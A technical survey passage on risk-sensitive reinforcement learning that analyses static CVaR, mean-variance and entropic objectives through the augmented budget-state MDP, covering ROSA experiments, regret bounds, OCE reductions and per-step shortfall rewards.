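The first test is a single decision. The agent picks a number a between −1 and 1 and receives a normally distributed reward whose mean and standard deviation are both 1 − |a|. Choosing a = 0 gives the highest mean and the highest risk, while a = 1 or a = −1 gives a reward of exactly 0. All four algorithms came very close to the best possible values for both mean-variance and CVaR.

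This is a meaningful test for mean-variance because the algorithm has to find a compromise. The objective is m − λm², so at λ = 1 the best choice is m = 0.5. The algorithm need not be very precise, because choosing 0.4 or 0.6 lowers the objective only from 0.25 to 0.24. This fits the results, in which the means and variances were further from their optimal values than the objective was.

The CVaR test is much weaker. The reward equals m(1 + Z), where Z is a standard normal variable, so its CVaR is m times a constant that depends only on α. The constant is 0.20 at α = 0.5 and −1.06 at α = 0.05, and it changes sign near α = 0.38. Above that level the best choice is m = 1, and below it the best choice is m = 0, so the algorithm only has to move m in the right direction until it reaches the end of its range. Each episode also has only one decision, with no past rewards to remember and no delay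 before the final reward, so the test leaves out the main difficulties of the augmented problem.

For entropic risk, Bisi and colleagues report only a trade-off between mean and variance, saying that they could not compute the optimum in closed form. But for a normal reward, entropic risk is m − βm²/2, so the best m is 1/β when β is at least 1, and they could have tested this objective as strictly as mean-variance. Entropic risk was also the hardest of the three objectives to train, and its exponential made some of the algorithms unstable, especially SAC and DDPG.

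The second problem, Point Reacher, has up to ten steps. The agent starts about 5 units from a target and moves along a line. Larger moves are less accurate, since the standard deviation of the error equals the size of the move.

Bisi and colleagues first used this task to measure how the transformation affects learning. They trained each algorithm to maximise the ordinary expected return, once in the original problem and once with the extra state variables and all the reward at the end. Over 20 runs, the transformation slowed learning slightly but did not seem to affect the final result. As expected, TRPO and PPO were affected less than the algorithms that reuse old experience.

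In the risk-averse runs with the mean-variance objective, greater caution produced a clear trade-off. TRPO gave the best trade-off, while SAC's results varied more. The results for CVaR were also good. Entropic risk showed no clear trade-off, probably because the chosen levels of caution were too similar. The optimum is unknown here, so these plots show that the policies became more cautious but not how close they came to the best CVaR.

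### Trading data and walking robots

The trading task uses daily values of the S&P 500 share index from the 1980s to 2019. Each episode starts on a random day and lasts 49 steps. The agent sees its current position, the time left, the current price and the ten previous prices. It then chooses to buy, sell or stay out of the market. Its reward is the day's profit or loss minus a small transaction cost.

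Bisi and colleagues ran ROSA with TRPO and compared it with three specialised algorithms: Liu and colleagues' method for mean-variance, the direct gradient for CVaR and a policy-gradient method for entropic risk. Each method used 15 million samples. For mean-variance and entropic risk, ROSA found policies with better combinations of mean and variance than the specialised algorithms did. It also learned faster and more steadily for mean-variance and CVaR.

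This supports the practical argument for a reduction, that a designer can use a better optimiser. But the competing mean-variance method was still far from convergence when training stopped, so the comparison shows that ROSA was faster, not that it would end up with a better policy. It also doesn't show whether the policy benefited from seeing its past rewards, because the optimiser changed at the same time. The training episodes came from the whole period, so the results are weak evidence about how the agents would trade in later years.

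The robot tasks were versions of Walker and Hopper with episodes of up to 500 steps. Noise proportional to the size of each action made forceful movements less predictable. Training used 6 million samples for Walker and 2 million for Hopper, with five runs of each.

| Task | Algorithm inside ROSA | Mean-variance | Entropic risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | TRPO and PPO | steady improvement | steady improvement | good at mild caution, difficult at strong caution |
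| Hopper | TRPO | steady improvement | steady improvement | steady improvement |

These results weaken the earlier conclusion that the variance of the whole return is too hard to optimise on such tasks. With TRPO or PPO instead of REINFORCE, the mean-variance objective trained stably on both robots. On Hopper, the policy trained with λ = 0.01 had a worse mean and a higher variance than the one trained with λ = 0.001, although a larger λ should reduce variance. Bisi and colleagues suspect that 2 million samples were too few. Both policies still had a clearly lower variance than the risk-neutral one.

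The transformation again had a drawback. When TRPO maximised the ordinary expected return on Hopper, it needed more samples with the extra variables and delayed reward than without them, although the two learning curves stayed fairly close. The transformation could not help in this comparison, because a risk-neutral agent has no use for its past rewards. Training for CVaR with and without the accumulated reward in the state would be a more informative test, but the paper does not do this.

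The plots for the robot tasks leave out the specialised algorithms. Bisi and colleagues say these performed very poorly and that omitting them made the plots easier to read. The poor performance is plausible, given the flat curves in the MVPI experiments, but readers cannot see how large the gap was or whether the omitted algorithms were still improving.

Bisi and colleagues attribute the trouble with CVaR on Walker to its known estimation problems. The batch size may have made these worse. TRPO used batches of 2,048, which must be a count of time steps, given the total of 6 million samples. Each batch therefore held about four full-length episodes, or more if the robot fell early. If α times the number of episodes is below 1, the best threshold for the batch is its lowest return. No return is then below the threshold, so every relabelled reward is zero. With four episodes, this happens at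 any α below 0.25. PPO's batches were twice as large, which lowers this limit on α to about 0.125. For the trading task, the listed settings imply about 700 episodes per batch, which gives a much better estimate of the tail.

### Where the alternation stalls

ROSA alternates between optimising b and optimising the policy instead of searching over all thresholds. Bisi and colleagues describe this as block coordinate descent, which optimises one group of variables while holding the rest fixed, and cite proofs that such methods converge to a local optimum. For CVaR, they say that errors in estimating b do not affect this convergence, and that the starting policy is more likely to determine which local optimum the algorithm reaches.

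The result can depend on the starting policy. In the two-stage example, a₁ is the gamble and a₂ gives a sure 0.5. At α = 0.25, an alternation that starts from "always a₂" sets b to 0.5 and stays at a CVaR of 0.5, although 0.75 is possible. In ROSA, every relabelled reward is then zero, so the algorithm inside it has nothing to learn from.

A little exploration does not help. Suppose the agent takes a₁ with probability p after a first reward of 0, and always takes a₂ after a 1. The return is then 0 with probability p/8, 0.5 with probability (1 − p)/2 and 1.5 otherwise. Averaging the worst quarter gives

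CVaR = 0.5 − 0.25p if p is at most 2/3, and 1.25p − 0.5 if it is higher.

| p | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The agent's CVaR exceeds that of "always a₂" only if it takes a₁ more than 80 per cent of the time after a 0. Gradual improvement cannot reach that point because CVaR first falls as the probability of a₁ rises from zero. "Always a₂" is therefore a local optimum along this path, and stalling there is consistent with the claim of local convergence.

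An untrained policy would probably get stuck in the same way. If it chooses between the actions at random, p = 0.5 and at least a quarter of its episodes return 0.5 or less, so the VaR is 0.5. At this threshold, choosing a₁ after a first reward of 0 can only do harm, because a₁ sometimes gives no reward. Training lowers p to 0, and the CVaR ends at 0.5. The same happens from any starting policy with p below 2/3, however it acts after a first reward of 1.

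The claim can also fail when the starting policy is "always a₁". This policy returns 0 or 1 with probability 1/8 each and at least 1.5 otherwise, so its VaR is 1 and its CVaR is 0.5. With b = 1, an agent that has already received a 1 cannot fall short of b, so both actions are equally good. After a 0, a₁ is better. "Always a₁" is therefore a best policy for b = 1, and b = 1 is a best threshold for "always a₁", so an algorithm that alternates between optimising the policy and the threshold exactly can stop there. But the policy is not a local optimum, because taking a₂ after a 1 with a small probability ε raises the CVaR to 0.5 + 0.25ε.

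The alternation stops because every threshold from 1 to 1.5 is equally good for "always a₁", and the VaR is the lowest of them. At any higher threshold in this range, a₂ would be strictly better after a 1. In practice, sampling noise would probably break the tie. In about half of batches, less than a quarter of the returns would be 1 or below, so ROSA would set b to 1.5. This would push the policy towards a₂ after a 1, and so towards the optimum.

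Bisi and colleagues observed that risk-averse agents explored too little and occasionally settled on poor local optima. They suggest starting from a trained risk-neutral policy. In the two-stage example, that policy is "always a₁", since a₁ yields 1.125 on average, and starting from it would work with some help from noise. But this approach does not always work. In the maze used by Greenberg and colleagues, training that started from a risk-neutral policy stayed on the short, dangerous path.

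Greenberg and colleagues' soft risk schedule would solve the two-stage example without relying on noise if the policy took past reward as an input. At α′ = 1, the agent learns to always take a₁. Once α′ drops below 0.625, the VaR of this policy is 1.5, and the agent learns to take a₂ after a reward of 1. The new policy still has a VaR of 1.5 at the target level of 0.25, so the agent keeps it.

The most direct remedy is to stop adjusting the threshold b to the current policy. With b fixed at its best value, 1.5, an agent that tries both actions in both situations can learn the best policy from any starting point. But the designer does not know the best threshold in advance, and testing a grid of thresholds takes a separate training run for each, unless a single policy learns to handle them all.

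## 2022 to 2025: guarantees for learning in the augmented problem

A policy that takes the budget as an input can learn to handle every threshold in a single training run. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used this idea in a policy-gradient method and proved that, under strict conditions, it reaches the highest possible static CVaR. Their work builds on earlier results about how many episodes an agent needs when it must learn the environment as it acts.

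### What a regret bound means

Such results usually limit the agent's regret. Suppose an agent plays K episodes and can change its policy between them. If CVaR* is the highest CVaR of any policy and πₖ is the policy used in episode k, then

Regret(K) = Σₖ [CVaR* − CVaR(πₖ)].

Typical bounds grow in proportion to √K. The average gap per episode then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

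In 2023, Wang and colleagues overstated the guarantee when they wrote that low CVaR regret ensures safe exploration. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 500 still allows the agent to follow the worst possible policy for 500 episodes. They also note that an even mixture of the K policies gives a single good policy. This works if the user picks one policy at random and keeps it, but picking again before every episode can lower the CVaR. For example, at α = 0.5, a sure return of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 2 otherwise. Tossing a coin between them before every episode gives a CVaR of 0.75.

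### How the number of episodes depends on α

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound for CVaR. Their algorithm estimates the environment from past episodes. Where it has little data, it shifts some probability to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step. It then plans in this optimistic model, with the reward so far as an extra state variable. The agent therefore favours actions it has rarely tried, and either earns a high return or learns that the model was too optimistic.

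With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and returns between 0 and 1, their regret bound grows as √(S³AHK)/α, leaving out constants and logarithms. The 2023 algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, applies the same kind of optimism to the shortfall:

1. Estimate the probabilities of the next states from past episodes.
2. Work backwards to find the smallest expected shortfall for every state and budget, subtracting a bonus that is larger for rarely tried actions.
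3. Choose the threshold b that maximises b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α.
4. Play one episode from that threshold and update the estimates.

This lowers the bound to √(SAK)/α. With 100 states and 25 steps, it is 500 times smaller than the earlier one.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, for α below 0.5, no algorithm can beat √(SAK/α) on every problem, up to constants. Their proof uses actions that are hard to tell apart but have very different CVaRs. Suppose an action returns 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is 0. If the probability of returning 0 is 0.045 instead, a tenth of the tail consists of 1s and the CVaR is 0.1. Telling the two probabilities apart takes on the order of 0.05/0.005² = 2,000 episodes. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two means would take at most about 100.

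The upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of 1/√α, or about 4.5 at α = 0.05. The 2023 paper closed this gap only for continuous returns whose density never falls below a fixed positive level. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) showed that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without this condition.

Rewards are non-negative, so a threshold of 0 never leaves a shortfall and scores 0 in step 3. The algorithm's chosen threshold must score at least as much, so its estimated mean shortfall is at most αb, and therefore at most α. Because the shortfall always lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed its mean, and so is at most α plus the estimation error. The improvement comes from this smaller variance, which leaves less noise to average out.

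The bound also contains terms that still grow as 1/α. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, Chen's conditions imply that these terms outweigh the √K term for about the first 6 billion episodes, even without the logarithms. Such bounds describe how a problem's difficulty scales, but they are of little use for predicting how long a training run will take.

### Why the budget adds no transition model

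Adding a budget with 100 possible values to a problem with 100 states gives 10,000 combined states. If the agent had to learn the dynamics of each one separately, the √S in the bound would grow tenfold.

The agent doesn't need separate data for each budget, because the budget's dynamics are known. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives r and moves to s′. A budget of 0.8 would have become 0.8 − r, a budget of 0.3 would have become 0.3 − r, and the next state would have been s′ in both cases, so this one step provides data for every budget. The agent still has to estimate next-state probabilities for only 100 states, although planning takes longer.

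Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, used this property in problems with too many states to list. They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are unknown vectors of d numbers. Their algorithm fits both to the observed transitions, adds an exploration bonus and plans with the budget as before. To come within ε of the best CVaR, it needs a number of episodes that grows as H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²), again without logarithms.

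The bound no longer depends on the number of states, but doubling the length of the episodes multiplies it by 128, and lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies it by 400. The algorithm takes random actions to collect its data, so the guarantee covers the policies it finds but not its behaviour during training.

Algorithms that do not learn a model lose part of this advantage. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues also analyses GOLF, an algorithm that learns values directly, in problems where most of what the agent observes is beyond its control. Because the values depend on the budget, the regret bound includes a factor equal to the square root of the number of possible returns, which is 10 when there are 100 possible returns. GOLF is also too slow to be practical. Policy gradient methods do not learn a model either, and their guarantee depends even more strongly on the number of thresholds.

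### One reduction for a family of risk measures

The 2025 reduction covers every optimised certainty equivalent (OCE). For a utility function u, the OCE of a return is

OCE(G) = max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }.

This is the form that Bisi and colleagues used, with g(b) = b and f(G, b) = u(G − b). Different choices of u give different risk measures. The last column of the table shows the largest absolute value of u on the interval from −1 to 1, a factor in the guarantees.

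| Risk measure | Utility u(t) | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 1 |
| CVaR | t/α below 0, and 0 above | 1/α |
| Entropic risk, with caution β > 0 | (1 − e^(−βt))/β | (e^β − 1)/β |
| Mean-variance, with caution c > 0 | t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c), then constant at 1/(4c) | 1 + c |
| Mean and CVaR, with weights w and 1 − w | wt above 0, and (w + (1 − w)/α)t below | w + (1 − w)/α |

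The mean-variance utility becomes flat instead of turning downwards, so very good returns don't lower the score. If no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c), the score is the usual mean-variance one. With c = 0.1, a free one-in-ten chance of winning 100 scores about 0.28 under this utility, compared with −80 under the ordinary formula.

Combining the mean with CVaR has a practical advantage over using CVaR alone. Returns above the threshold also affect the reward, so differences between successful episodes influence training.

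To optimise any of these measures, the designer tracks the budget as before and gives the agent a final reward of u(G − b). The earlier proof for CVaR still holds with this utility in place of the shortfall, so the best risk-neutral policy from the best threshold has the highest OCE of any policy.

Regret bounds also carry over. If the augmented problem's rewards are scaled to a maximum size of 1, an optimistic algorithm's OCE regret is at most its regret in that problem times the value in the last column. For CVaR at α = 0.05 the factor is 20. For entropic risk it is about 29 at β = 5 and about 2,200 at β = 10, so strong risk aversion can loosen the bound much more with an exponential utility than with CVaR.

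*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) studies the related question of how many samples are needed to evaluate policies under static risk measures. Its bound grows as 1/ε² for accuracy ε and matches the optimal rate when the risk measure is the ordinary mean.

### Several tail levels at once

Spectral risk measures mix CVaRs at different levels, so a designer can account for both the worst 1 per cent and the worst 10 per cent of episodes. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) extended the augmented problem to these measures in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*.

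With two levels α₁ and α₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, each CVaR has its own threshold, and the agent's final payment becomes

−w₁(b₁ − G)⁺/α₁ − w₂(b₂ − G)⁺/α₂.

The inner problem is still an ordinary MDP. The payment depends only on the total reward, so without discounting the agent needs just one extra state variable. But the outer search now covers pairs of thresholds. A grid of 100 values for each gives 10,000 pairs, and a third level would give a million combinations. (The mean is the same as CVaR at α = 1 and needs no threshold, which is why mixing it with a single CVaR still gives an OCE.)

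A general spectral measure can mix infinitely many levels, in which case the outer problem searches over functions instead of numbers. In terms of rewards, the candidates are increasing concave functions of the return. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that a best function exists and show how to replace the search with a finite one whose error the designer can set in advance. They apply this to an insurer that chooses a new reinsurance contract in every period to keep its capital costs low.

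### Training on every threshold

The policy-gradient method of Wang and colleagues assumes that the return can take only finitely many values. Call the set of these values B. The method then works as follows:

1. Start each training episode with a threshold drawn at random from B, with equal probabilities.
2. Let an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm improve the policy π(a | s, b) and estimate its value V(s₁, b) for every starting threshold.
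3. Choose the threshold in B with the highest b + V(s₁, b), and run the policy from there.

This can avoid the stalling of ROSA's alternation because the training thresholds do not depend on the current policy. In the two-stage example, where the alternation can get stuck on the safe action a₂, the possible returns are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Under the new method, a fifth of the episodes start from b = 1.5. In these episodes, after a first reward of 0, the gamble a₁ leaves an expected shortfall of 0.375, while a₂ leaves 1, so the agent has a reason to learn a₁. After a first reward of 1, the budget is 0.5, and a₂ is better because it leaves no shortfall. Once the agent has learned both responses, step 3 picks b = 1.5 and the CVaR is 0.75.

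A flat tail also does less harm, because some of the thresholds lie above it.

However, the agent does much of its training on thresholds it will never use. With 100 thresholds, only 1 per cent of episodes start from the best one. Some of the other episodes help indirectly, since an episode that starts with a higher threshold can reach the same budget after a few rewards. A neural network may also generalise between similar budgets, but improving its behaviour at one budget can make it worse at another.

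### The global bound

Let πₖ be the policy after update k and b̂ₖ the threshold chosen for it. For CVaR, the guarantee is

Σₖ [CVaR* − CVaR(πₖ, b̂ₖ)] ≤ |B| × { R(K)/α + 2Σₖ εₖ }.

Here |B| is the number of thresholds and εₖ is the average error in the value estimates. R(K) is an upper bound on the total gap between the algorithm's policies and the best policy in the augmented problem, averaged over the thresholds and with rewards scaled to a maximum size of 1.

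The factor 1/α comes from the size of the rewards. The factor |B| appears because the algorithm is only known to do well on average over the thresholds. If the average gap over 100 thresholds is δ, the policy could be perfect at 99 of them and have a gap of 100δ at the one that matters. With 100 thresholds and α = 0.05, the two factors multiply to 2,000, so an average excess shortfall of 0.0001 could lower CVaR by 0.2 when returns range from 0 to 1. This is the worst case. If the gap is similar at all thresholds, only the factor 1/α = 20 remains.

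Wang and colleagues apply the bound to natural policy gradient, the method behind TRPO and PPO. It measures the size of an update by how much the action probabilities change. With a separate set of probabilities for each state and budget, and exact values, the update is

new π(a | s, b) ∝ old π(a | s, b) × exp(η Q(s, b, a)),

where η is the step size and Q(s, b, a) is the expected final payment after taking action a. In this setting R(K) stays below a multiple of H no matter how many updates the algorithm makes, so the average gap shrinks as 1/K. With H = 10 and the factor of 2,000, the bound reaches 0.01 after something like 2 million updates, each of which requires exact values for the current policy. Earlier guarantees for risk-sensitive policy gradients promised only a local optimum in the limit, so this is a real advance, although the number is far from practical.

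### Improvement from one update to the next

The second guarantee concerns the quantity

L(π) = max over b in B of { b + V(s₁, b) },

where V is the true value of policy π. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, L(π) is never above the CVaR that π achieves from the maximising threshold. According to the theorem, an update can lower L by at most |B| times the error allowed for that update. With exact updates, L would never fall.

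The proof has a gap because it assumes only that each update improves the average value over all thresholds. The value at the threshold that determines L can still fall. For example, an update might raise the value by 0.2 at one threshold and lower it by 0.1 at another. The average improves, but L falls if the second threshold was the best and the first still has a much lower value.

The conclusion holds for natural policy gradient with exact values and separate probabilities for every state and budget, because no update then lowers the value at any threshold. PPO with a neural network does not guarantee this. Even where the theorem applies, it concerns L rather than CVaR, which can still fall between updates as long as it stays above L.

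### What the guarantees require

Returns must take finitely many values. Wang and colleagues point out that many safety-critical tasks have discrete rewards; in sepsis treatment, for example, the reward is the patient's status at discharge. The designer can round continuous rewards. Rounding each reward up to a multiple of 0.001 changes the return of a ten-step episode, and therefore its CVaR, by at most 0.01. But it creates about 1,000 thresholds, which raises the factor at α = 0.05 from 2,000 to 20,000.

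Policy gradient methods, unlike optimistic algorithms, do not direct exploration towards untried states and actions. Starting episodes from every threshold ensures that the budget varies, but it does not take the agent to rarely visited states of the original problem. The analysis for approximate policies therefore assumes that the training episodes cover the states the best policy would visit.

Finally, the value estimates must be accurate because they determine which threshold the agent uses. With |B| = 100, an average error of 0.001 can cause a loss of 0.2. Errors in the policy updates add a term to R(K) that grows in proportion to K, so the average gap levels off above zero. The factor |B|/α multiplies this remainder as well.

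### Simulations on two states

Wang and colleagues tested both their methods on the two-stage example with six objectives. The table gives averages over ten runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Objective | Optimistic method | Natural policy gradient | Best Markov policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.0 |
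| Mean minus variance | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.06 ± 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1.25 ± 0.01 | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Entropic risk, β = 2 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.91 |

Both methods beat the best Markov policy on CVaR and mean-variance. For entropic risk, where a Markov policy is already optimal, the extra state variable did little harm.

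At α = 0.25, natural policy gradient averaged 0.71 against an optimum of 0.75, with a much wider interval than the optimistic method. One or two of the ten runs staying at a Markov policy with a CVaR of 0.5 while the rest found the optimum would produce roughly this result, but this is a guess because the paper does not list individual runs.

Two design choices helped the neural networks reach 0.75 after their long plateau at a Markov policy. A penalty kept the action probabilities away from zero, so the policy could still change after settling on one action. The policy network also had a separate input for each possible budget, because training was less stable and often diverged when the budget was given as a single number. This encoding becomes awkward when there are thousands of possible budgets rather than a handful.

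This small problem shows that the method can learn to react to past rewards, but it provides very little evidence about larger problems. Only one decision matters, every episode visits both states, and the final reward arrives right after that decision, so exploration and credit assignment are almost trivial. With five thresholds and α = 0.25, the factor in the global bound is only 20. Wang and colleagues call the example a proof of concept and leave tasks such as robotics to future work.

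### Policies that do not see the budget

The guarantees above do not extend to a Markov policy on the original state. Such a policy receives the same input in situations that require different actions, so the theory of ordinary MDPs does not apply. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* supports using Markov policies mainly by citing their practical performance in earlier studies.

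A small change to the two-stage example shows that plain gradient ascent can miss even the best Markov policy. Let a₂ pay 0.6 instead of 0.5, and let the agent take a₁ with probability q regardless of the first reward. At α = 0.25,

CVaR = 0.6 − 0.3q if q is at most 2/3, and 0.2 + 0.3q if it is higher.

"Always a₂" therefore has a CVaR of 0.6 and "always a₁" has a CVaR of 0.5, with a dip to 0.4 between them. A policy that reacts to the first reward would get 0.75. If training starts with q above 2/3, small steps along the exact gradient lead to "always a₁" and stop there, so no theorem can guarantee that this method finds the best Markov policy from every starting point. This example does not show whether a different algorithm could find that policy efficiently.

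## 2024 to 2026: spreading the tail signal over the episode

In the augmented problem, the agent receives no reward until the episode ends, when it receives the negative of the shortfall. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tried to give it feedback at every step while still targeting static CVaR. Two of the resulting rewards are the same, and some of the other methods are exact only under conditions that are easy to miss.

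### Why a single final reward is hard to learn from

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a mistake at step 3 loses 10 points. The agent receives this loss at step 3 in the original problem, but only at step 100 in the augmented problem, where it is mixed with everything else that affected the return. REINFORCE weights all the actions equally, so it needs many episodes to average out the effects of the other 99.

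A value function V(s, b) helps only once it is accurate. If the algorithm updates each value from the value of the next state, only the last step provides a learning signal at first. That signal then moves back one step per round of updates, so it can take about 97 rounds to reach step 3. Methods that combine predictions from several steps need fewer rounds.

If the episode never ends, the reward never arrives. For infinite episodes with discounting, Bäuerle and Ott's recursion is

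V(s, b) = max over a of γ E[V(s′, (b − r)/γ)].

The equation uses the original reward r only to update the budget and adds no reward to the value, so V = 0 satisfies it. Muni and colleagues prove that this is the only bounded solution. If M is the largest absolute value of V, the right-hand side is at most γM in absolute value, so M ≤ γM. Since γ < 1, M must be 0.

The correct solution is the negative of the smallest expected shortfall. It also satisfies the equation, but it is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as b rises. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee holds only within a restricted class of unbounded functions. A calculation that starts from −(b)⁺ reaches the correct solution, but a table that starts at zero stays at zero, so every action appears equally good. Muni and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to keep a neural network or a Q-learning algorithm inside the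 restricted class. Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem because the final reward determines the values, but that reward is still delayed.

### Paying for each change in the shortfall

Muni and colleagues replace the final payment with a reward at every step:

r̃ₜ = (bₜ)⁺ − (bₜ − rₜ)⁺.

The first term is the shortfall the agent would have if it earned nothing more, and the second is the same quantity after the reward rₜ. The agent therefore receives the amount by which each reward reduces its shortfall.

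To see that the objective is the same, recall that the budget changes by bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − rₜ)/γ. The second term is then γ(bₜ₊₁)⁺, and the discounted sum over T steps is

Σₜ γᵗ [ (bₜ)⁺ − γ(bₜ₊₁)⁺ ] = (b)⁺ − γᵀ(b_T)⁺ = (b)⁺ − (b − G)⁺.

Every term in the middle cancels. The result is minus the shortfall plus (b)⁺, which no policy can change, so the best policy for a given threshold is the same as before. The constant does matter when comparing thresholds, and the outer problem has to subtract it again:

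best CVaR = max over b of { b − (b)⁺/α + V̄(s₀, b)/α },

where V̄ is the best expected sum of the new rewards.

Muni and colleagues illustrate the method with an episode whose rewards are 1, −3, 1 and then 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.

| Step | Original reward | Budget before | New reward | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
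| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The original return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is 0.25 below the threshold. The new rewards also add up to −0.25 after discounting. Under the old scheme, the agent would never receive this reward, and its budget would double at every step.

While the budget stays positive, the new reward equals the original one. While it stays at or below zero, the new reward is 0, because the agent has already reached the threshold. In the two-stage example with b = 1.5, if the first reward is 1, the agent receives 1 immediately and has a budget of 0.5 left. The gamble a₁ is then worth only 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 for the safe action a₂. If the first reward is 0, a₁ is worth 1.125 and a₂ is still worth 0.5, so the agent correctly chooses a₂ in the first case and a₁ in the second.

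The new reward does not change the expected policy gradient. From step t onwards, the new rewards add up to (bₜ)⁺ minus the final shortfall, measured in the units of step t. Since (bₜ)⁺ depends only on what happened before the action, it acts as a baseline. With a perfect value function, each action would have the same advantage under both schemes. The new reward helps earlier in training, when the value function is still poor, because the baseline removes some of the noise from past rewards.

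How much it helps depends on the signs of the rewards. For example, if an episode has 100 undiscounted steps, each with a reward of −1 or, if something fails, −10, and the threshold is −150, the agent can lose 150 points before the new reward differs from 0. The feedback is again late. Adding 10 to every reward and 1,000 to the threshold fixes this. The reward at each step is then 9 or 0, the threshold is 850, and the agent receives feedback from the first step. The CVaR of every policy rises by 1,000, so the best policy stays the same. This works because every episode has the same length. Otherwise, the extra points would reward longer episodes.

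### A recursion that converges

The new reward gives a Bellman equation with a payment in it:

V̄(s, b) = max over a of { r̃ + γ E[V̄(s′, (b − r)/γ)] }.

Its solution V̄ is bounded. Subtracting G from b changes the positive part by at most |G|, so |V̄| is at most the largest possible value of |G|. If each reward lies between −R and R, this bound is R/(1 − γ).

Muni and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a γ-contraction: applying it to two bounded functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. The reward r̃ is the same for both functions, so it cancels and leaves only their difference multiplied by γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to V̄ from any bounded starting point. At γ = 0.9, 66 updates reduce the largest error by at least a factor of 1,000.

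The budget can also be restricted to the range from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ). Above that range, every possible return falls short of the budget, and the agent maximises its expected return. Below it, no return can fall short, and every action is equally good. Discounting pushes the budget towards one of these extremes, so late in a long episode a CVaR agent is either risk-neutral or indifferent between actions. For example, with γ = 0.9 and R = 10, a budget of 1 reaches the upper limit of 100 after about 44 steps without a reward.

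### The cost of rounding the budget

A table needs a finite list of budgets, so the algorithm rounds the budget to a grid after every step. If the grid has spacing Δ, each rounding changes the value by at most Δ. The first rounding counts with weight γ, the next with γ² and so on, for a total of γΔ/(1 − γ). The outer problem divides the value by α, so the CVaR of the resulting policy is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

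below the optimum. Muni and colleagues prove this for problems without positive rewards and describe how to adapt it to problems without negative ones.

The experiments use γ = 0.9 and 5,000 budgets between −110 and 110, which gives a spacing of 0.044. The error bound is then 0.4 at α = 1, 7.9 at α = 0.05 and 39.6 at α = 0.01, in a problem where returns lie between −100 and 0. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 at α = 0.05 would take about 400,000 budgets.

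Rounding the budget in both directions provides a more useful check. With non-positive rewards, always rounding up gives a value that is too low and always rounding down gives one that is too high, so the two values bracket the best CVaR. The designer can refine the grid until the gap is small enough. The policy found by rounding up also has a true CVaR at least as high as the calculated value. The 2015 risk-level recursion, by contrast, could make a policy look safer than it was.

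### Tests in a gridworld

The test problem is a 4 by 5 grid that a robot must cross to reach a goal. The penalty for each step is 1 point, or 10 in a crater, and the robot moves in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. Muni and colleagues solved it with value iteration, which uses the transition probabilities, and with Q-learning, which learns from experience.

Because the budget's dynamics are known, their Q-learning algorithm can use each real step to update the entries for all 5,000 budgets in that state and action. It converges if the agent tries every action in every original state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably, and it does not need to visit every budget. (The experiments kept the step size above a small minimum, so they do not quite meet the second condition.)

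One run of either algorithm gives policies for all levels of α, and Muni and colleagues simulated each policy 10,000 times. As α fell, the robot entered craters less often and the worst returns improved. For small α, the policies from both algorithms had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two algorithms agreed closely except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot begins to prefer a longer, safer route to the corridor at the bottom of the grid. Q-learning had converged after about 50,000 training iterations, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank as the grid became finer.

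These results support the theory, but they do not show how much the new reward speeds up learning, because the experiments do not compare it with the old final reward or with another CVaR method. Discounting also weakens the protection. A crater entered after 20 steps lowers the return by only 1.2 points, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Muni and colleagues test only tabular methods and leave neural networks to future work.

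### Capping the return

A year earlier, *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) had arrived at almost the same reward from a different starting point. The direct CVaR gradient discards every episode outside the worst fraction α. *Return Capping* instead keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C, so the agent maximises E[min(G, C)].

Since min(G, C) = C − (C − G)⁺, this is the inner problem with threshold b = C. The method is therefore exact if C is the VaR of the best policy, which Mead and colleagues also prove directly. Their policy takes as input the original state and the reward so far, as exactness requires.

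They also spread the capped return over the episode. If Rₜ is the total reward up to and including step t, the agent receives

min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C).

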